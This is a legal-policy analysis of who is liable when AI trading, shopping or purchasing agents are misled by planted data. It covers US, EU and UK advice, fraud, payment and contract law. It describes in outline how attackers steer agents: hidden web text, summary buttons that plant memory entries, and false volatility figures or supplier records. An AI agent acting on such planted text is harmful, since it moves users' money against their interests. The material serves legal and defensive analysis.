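The SEC's best-known cases against robo-advisers concern what firms told their clients. Wealthfront paid $250,000 in 2018 after telling clients it would watch for trades that could cancel a tax benefit and then failing to do so. In 2022, three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over robo-adviser portfolios that held large amounts of cash. Schwab earned money from the cash and had found in its own analysis that these allocations would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. Betterment paid $9 million in 2023 over misleading statements about its automated tax service, which also had coding errors.

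Outsiders caused none of these problems. A closer parallel is the SEC's 2025 case against Two Sigma, a hedge-fund manager rather than a robo-adviser. An employee made unauthorised changes to the models that chose the firm's investments. Two Sigma had known for years that staff could do this but hadn't properly fixed the weakness. It paid $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out.

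The SEC did not treat the employee's misconduct as an excuse for Two Sigma. The same reasoning could apply to a robo-adviser that knew its agent would accept any figure from a data feed and did not guard against false ones. But Two Sigma controlled its own models and had been warned about them, while a robo-adviser may have had no warning about a vendor's data.

Regulators also act when firms neglect protections against outsiders. Hunter reports that on the day the SEC published its 2027 priorities, it settled, for a $175,000 penalty, with an adviser that had failed to put its identity-theft programme into practice. There appears to be no public case in which planted information changed a regulated firm's advice.

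### Whether suitability can serve as a defence

On one view, suitability is a test of outcomes. It compares the portfolio with the client, so it works whether a mismatch comes from a poisoned memory, a forged web page or the model's own bias. An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this view. When they compared each stock's true risk with the client's limit, they found damage that didn't show up in the usual quality score. A rule based on outcomes also doesn't need to be amended each time someone invents a new attack.

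British regulators favour this approach. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* describes a 2026 review of AI in retail finance that kept the focus on outcomes rather than technology. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the overall framework "remains sound" because it was designed to cope with changing business models.

The opposing view is that the rules assume honest data. They were written to deal with clients who misunderstood a question and firms that favoured their own products. They let a firm trust what its client tells it, within limits, but barely address the possibility that a third party might have rewritten her answers or falsified the product's risk. Wu and colleagues could measure the damage in their test only because they had kept the true scores. A firm that judges outcomes by the altered scores will find nothing wrong. A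 commentator in Retail Banker International makes the related complaint that outcomes become harder to demonstrate as AI makes more of the decisions.

The questionnaire is also a noisy standard. Bakshi and colleagues found that people often change their answers about risk, and that the percentage models recommend holding in stocks then changes by an average of 24 points or more. An attack that changed the stock allocation by 24 points could therefore look like the result of a client changing their answers.

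But this noise affects some parts of the profile much more than others. Suppose our client should have 10% of her $40,000 in stocks, and an attacker raises that to 34%. Her risk answer may not reveal the problem, since plenty of savers would accept 34%. The date and the amount she needs are much firmer. If stocks fell by 30% just before she bought, the extra $9,600 in stocks would cost her $2,880, leaving $64,720 for her deposit, which is less than the $65,000 she could manage with.

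Suitability is therefore a better defence than its critics allow, provided the firm tests the outcome against facts that neither the agent nor an outsider can change. These include a purchase date, a minimum deposit and a fund's official price history, but not a risk score from the same feed that misled the agent. The rules specify which qualities a firm should compare, but except for ESMA's guidance, they offer little help in deciding whose figures to trust.

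## Agents that fall outside the advice rules, and who answers for the loss

Suitability rules bind firms that give investment advice or manage clients' money. Many of the agents people used in 2026 came from companies that say they do neither. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent trades from a type of self-directed account, in which the customer makes the decisions and the broker only carries them out. If our client connects her own agent to such an account and the agent puts her house deposit into shares, the broker will treat the purchase as her choice.

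Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, states that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents or guarantee that their output is suitable. The customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. The same page advertises an agent that comes ready to review the customer's portfolio and trade, which makes the broker seem more involved than the disclaimer suggests.

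| Agent | Why suitability rules may not apply | Main protection left |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own agent in a self-directed account | The broker says it recommends nothing, and the developer is not a registered adviser | Fraud law and the broker's duties in handling orders |
| General assistant | Its developer says it gives information, not advice | Consumer law |
| Shopping agent | The rules cover investments, not goods | Consumer and payment law |
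| Company's purchasing agent | The rules cover investments, and the company is not a consumer | Contract and procurement law |

A self-directed account has some safeguards. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes, but a $24,000 order from a funded account does neither. In the European Union, a firm that carries out orders without advising must usually ask whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product. It doesn't have to ask about her goals, and it can skip the knowledge and experience check when she orders something simple, such as a listed share or an ordinary fund.

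### What counts as advice

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. It exempts genuine publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same opinions. For brokers, the test is whether they make a "recommendation", which is something a customer could reasonably take as a call to action. Tailoring a statement to the customer makes it more likely to count as one.

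In the EU, MiFID II defines advice as a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. A recommendation counts only if it is for a particular investment and the firm either presents it as suitable for the person receiving it or bases it on their circumstances. Recommendations made only to the public don't count.

The United Kingdom has two tests for regulated investment advice. For most firms that the FCA has already authorised, only personal recommendations count. For a company with no authorisation, advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment can count even if it isn't tailored to the person asking. On paper, the definition is therefore wider for an unauthorised AI company than for an authorised bank.

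The table applies these tests to an assistant whose unlicensed developer charges a subscription. The answers are estimates because the boundaries are largely untested for AI.

| What the assistant does | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what a share fund is | Not advice | Not advice | Not advice |
| Calls a named fund a good buy, knowing nothing about the client | Unclear | Probably not advice | Probably advice |
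| Compares three named funds with her four-year deadline | Unclear | Unclear | Probably advice |
| Names the fund that suits her best | Probably advice | Probably advice | Probably advice |
| Buys the fund without asking her | Probably acting as an adviser | Probably managing a portfolio | Probably managing investments |

A client could go from the first row to the fourth in ten minutes, and both the client and the developer might miss the change. Li and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock generated artificial conversations and tested whether language models could detect the advice in them. In some conversations, each reply moved a little closer to a recommendation. In others, the conversation as a whole counted as advice, although no single sentence did. The models were much worse at detecting the second kind, even when given examples. A filter that checks one reply at a time would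 be a poor way to keep an assistant outside the advice rules.

A disclaimer doesn't settle whether the advice rules apply, because regulators look at what a service does. They also have to decide who counts as the adviser. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, notes that it could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers expect the SEC to decide case by case, possibly with years of litigation.

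British regulators have taken a clearer position. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, reports the FCA's published view that users of general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated advice, and argues that this view deserves serious scrutiny. His doubt seems reasonable for the last two rows of the table. An AI company could compare its general tool to a search engine, which isn't in the business of advising, but the comparison is weaker if the tool asks users when they need the money. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a review for the FCA accepted that continuous, adaptive recommendations from a chatbot may start to look like regulated advice.

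### Fraud when only a machine reads the lie

Fraud and market-manipulation laws apply to the outsider whether or not anyone gave advice. An American court sent the man behind the fake Emulex press release to prison for 44 months. The main US provision, Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits people from spreading information that they know or should know is false if it is likely to give false signals about an investment's supply, demand or price.

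If only an agent read the lie, the outsider could argue that nobody was deceived. That argument is weak under the EU rule, which applies to the signal regardless of who received it. It is also weak against the SEC, which doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement, only that the outsider acted with the required intent or recklessness and that the fact would have mattered to a reasonable investor. England's Fraud Act 2006 removed most of the doubt there, because lying to a machine can count as a false representation even if no human is involved.

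A client who sues for her own losses under Rule 10b-5 has a harder task, because she must normally show reliance. She would argue that she relied on the false figure through her agent, as an employer relies on what an assistant has read. This argument seems right, but it rests on the analogy between the agent and an assistant.

Fraud law covers planted facts better than planted instructions, because an instruction such as "Buy this fund" is neither true nor false. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a case about a hacker who traded on stolen earnings figures, a US appeals court held that lying about one's identity to get into a computer is deceptive, but doubted whether exploiting a weakness in code is. By that reasoning, an instruction disguised as the client's is deceptive, while a bare command may be closer to hacking. In 2025, a trial judge threw out Avraham Eisenberg's wire-fraud conviction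 for draining the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets, partly because the platform ran automatically and had no rule that he falsely implied he would follow when he traded. An outsider who publishes a false volatility figure can't make that argument, because the figure is a false statement.

LexBlog raises a different problem about intent. American law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them, and it is unclear who has that intent if an agent does this by its own logic. Intent is easier to attribute when an outsider steers the agent, because the outsider is a person with a purpose. The client could still get into trouble if a stranger's text led her agent to trade in a way that looked manipulative. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees testing its in-house agent before release, makes the tester fully responsible for such trading "regardless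 of whether you intended it". Those are not the public terms, and a contract can't supply the intent that a crime requires, but they indicate that a broker would like the agent's user to be responsible.

### Consumer law and the EU's AI Act

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, which assumes a human audience. When an outsider steers an agent with a false figure, the agent often repeats that figure to the client when explaining its choice, so the false claim still reaches a person. A website button that offers a summary but also plants an entry in the memory of the client's assistant deceives the client directly.

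A practice can be unfair without being deceptive, but it must cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Text hidden from people but readable by their agents seems to meet this test, since shoppers can't avoid text they can't see. The FTC can't recover money for everyone who loses it, and individuals can't sue under its statute, though many states have similar laws that let them. Under EU law on unfair commercial practices, the test is whether a practice would lead the average consumer to make a purchase they would not otherwise have made. It is unsettled whether the average consumer now includes one who uses an agent.

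The EU's AI Act offers limited protection here. It counts credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among its high-risk uses, but not investment advice or shopping. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A seller's own chatbot might break that rule, but a promoter who only writes a web page isn't supplying an AI system. Developers of the most powerful models have separate testing and cybersecurity duties, but these concern large-scale risks and don't give a saver a claim for her losses.

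### Payments that the client's own agent made

Payment law often entitles consumers to a refund of unauthorised payments. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave her card or login, unless she had told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

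Suppose planted text gets an agent to send a client's money to a thief. Her bank would argue that the transfer was authorised because she gave the agent access. She would argue that she never gave the thief access, and that he made the transfer by manipulating her agent, much as he might have used a stolen password. The Act was written for people with cards and codes, and it can be read either way. In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form, so a signed mandate that names the permitted payees could decide the case in her favour.

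Steering is much harder to fit into these rules. If the agent buys a real fund with her money, she consented to an investment and received one. The American Act also excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy securities through a regulated broker. Britain requires banks to refund up to £85,000 to many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. But a poor investment in a genuine fund isn't that kind of fraud, and it is unclear whether the scheme covers a payment when only the agent was tricked.

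Companies have even less protection. Under the commercial code that American states have adopted, a business generally bears the loss if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on.

Liability for agents' purchases is also unresolved for retailers, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which is based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Far more of the managers believe that agents are already buying from their companies than feel they have the standards or guidance they need.

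### Contracts and tenders

A company usually can't escape a contract by saying that its software agreed to it. American law recognises contracts made by electronic agents, even if no person reviewed the terms. But if supplier A wins by lying, the company may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages for misrepresentation. It would need to show that A misstated a fact and that the misstatement led to the contract. An invented record of late deliveries by B is a false statement of fact, but calling 20% the "standard" discount rate is closer to an opinion, which usually isn't grounds for a claim if the speaker honestly holds it. The company might lose the same $10,600 in both cases but have a good claim only over the invented record.

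Courts have had to decide whose beliefs matter when programs make contracts with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a platform failed. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. It considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the software could only do what he had programmed it to do. The same method would give little guidance for an AI agent, because its developer does not know which suppliers the agent will deal with.

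Public tenders have stricter rules. An EU authority may exclude a bidder that negligently provides misleading information that could materially influence the award, even if it fooled no one. In the United States, knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and a statement is material if it was capable of influencing the decision. These rules would cover a false claim that only an evaluator's AI system read, but finding such a claim is harder than applying the rules to it.

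### One loss and five candidates

Suppose a promoter publishes a volatility figure for his fund that is half the true one, and a data app passes it on. Our client's own agent relies on that figure and moves $24,000 of her savings into the fund through a self-directed account. The fund falls by 30%, and she loses $7,200.

| Who might bear the loss | What they would argue | The main reply |
|---|---|---|
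| Client | She gave the agent her deadline and never saw the figure | She chose the agent, let it trade and accepted the broker's terms |
| Agent's developer | It sold a general tool, and a careful person would have believed the figure too | It sold the tool for this use, knowing that false text can mislead it |
| Broker | It carried out a valid order and recommended nothing | It promotes agents and chooses which apps to offer them |
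| Data provider | It passed on someone else's figure and promised nothing about accuracy | It charged for data that it should have checked |
| Promoter | The figure was an estimate, and the market caused the loss | He knew it was false and earned fees from it |

The promoter deserves the blame, but he may be abroad, anonymous or broke. Even if the investor finds him, she has to prove that his lie caused her loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't recover just because a false statement led them to pay too much. The promoter would say that every share fund fell that month. Her best answer is that he had concealed the risk of such a large fall.

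The broker is much easier to find, and its disclaimers protect it less than they seem to, because American securities law voids any contract term that waives a firm's legal duties. The terms help the broker argue that it made no recommendation, but they can't cancel the resulting duty if a regulator or arbitrator decides that it did. That finding is more likely if she used the broker's own agent than if she brought her own. The employee agreement calls Robinhood's in-house agent a "first-party experience", although it attributes the output to the outside company that runs the model. It also states that Robinhood approves third-party add-ons but doesn't independently verify their content, so a broker with similar public terms could blame the data provider, which could then blame the promoter.

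The developer has strong defences too. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract, and the developer's contract with her probably limits what she can claim. The EU's product-liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not investment losses.

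She would probably bear most or all of the $7,200 loss herself. A lawyer could easily cost more than that, and she may never learn about the false figure. If a regulated robo-adviser had made the same purchase, the firm would have had to check that the fund suited her. The difference comes from the kind of account she opened, which many savers wouldn't think about.

### Warnings from banks and lawmakers

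On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping agents. They warned that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers were keen on agents but did not know whether an agent would act in their interests or whom to turn to if something went wrong.

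The banks' worries included agents that type customers' card details into websites and agents that guide users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks plan to propose that companies disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. Disclosure would help settle who made a payment, and an explanation could reveal a false figure if someone checked it. The banks also have a commercial interest, since some of those payment methods compete with their cards.

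In the United States, pressure has come from Congress. On 23 June, House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about agents that trade for retail investors. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers bear. One question covers steering almost exactly, asking whether the SEC has assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, prompt injection or social-media rumours. The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive analytics. (The published copy has seven signatures, although Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight signatories.)

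They asked for answers by 31 July. The blogger elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

### The case for leaving the law alone

Atkins had given his general view before the letter arrived, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He calls it an understandable mistake to think that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. He compares AI to the telegraph and the ticker tape, and praises the SEC of the 1990s for letting electronic trading develop before writing rules to fit it. Firms, he says, "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* similarly notes that its rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when member firms use AI.

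This principle works well for a robo-adviser. It is less helpful for a self-directed account, where the broker would say that the customer deployed the tool. It also can't be used to answer several of the lawmakers' questions, which are about who "deploys" an agent.

Supporters of existing law have a stronger argument, which is that stricter rules could leave people without help. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, says that British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts and that AI could help people make better decisions. A fifth of British adults are already open to letting AI decide for them. The FCA says individual regulated advice is often expensive. If every assistant that discussed a savings account had to meet the full duties of an adviser, some developers would probably make their assistants refuse, and people who couldn't afford an adviser would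 get no help. Our client would then avoid the risk of a steered agent, but she might be misled by advertising instead.

TLT points out that AI platforms can influence the same choices as regulated firms without having the same obligations. An exemption meant to keep advice cheap could therefore draw customers towards the services that protect them least. Insurance Journal reports that more than a quarter of British consumers trust general AI tools for financial advice, and few realise that the usual protections don't apply.

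There are options between full advice duties and none. Since April 2026, authorised British firms have been able to offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of similar consumers, without giving individual advice. Regulators could also attach duties to the purchase rather than the conversation, by requiring whoever lets an agent place orders to check them against a few limits set by the client. An assistant could then explain funds without triggering those duties. The checks would add to brokers' costs, and brokers could reasonably object that customers open self-directed accounts because they don't want a broker's opinion, though the limits would be the customer's own.

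In Britain, HM Treasury and the FCA agreed in April to study how AI affects the boundary of regulation. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the Mills Review found in July that the boundary was broadly sound and did not recommend extending it yet. It recommended that the FCA start a short inquiry into general-purpose models within three to six months, or by January 2027. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA is expected to clarify how its existing rules apply to autonomous AI.
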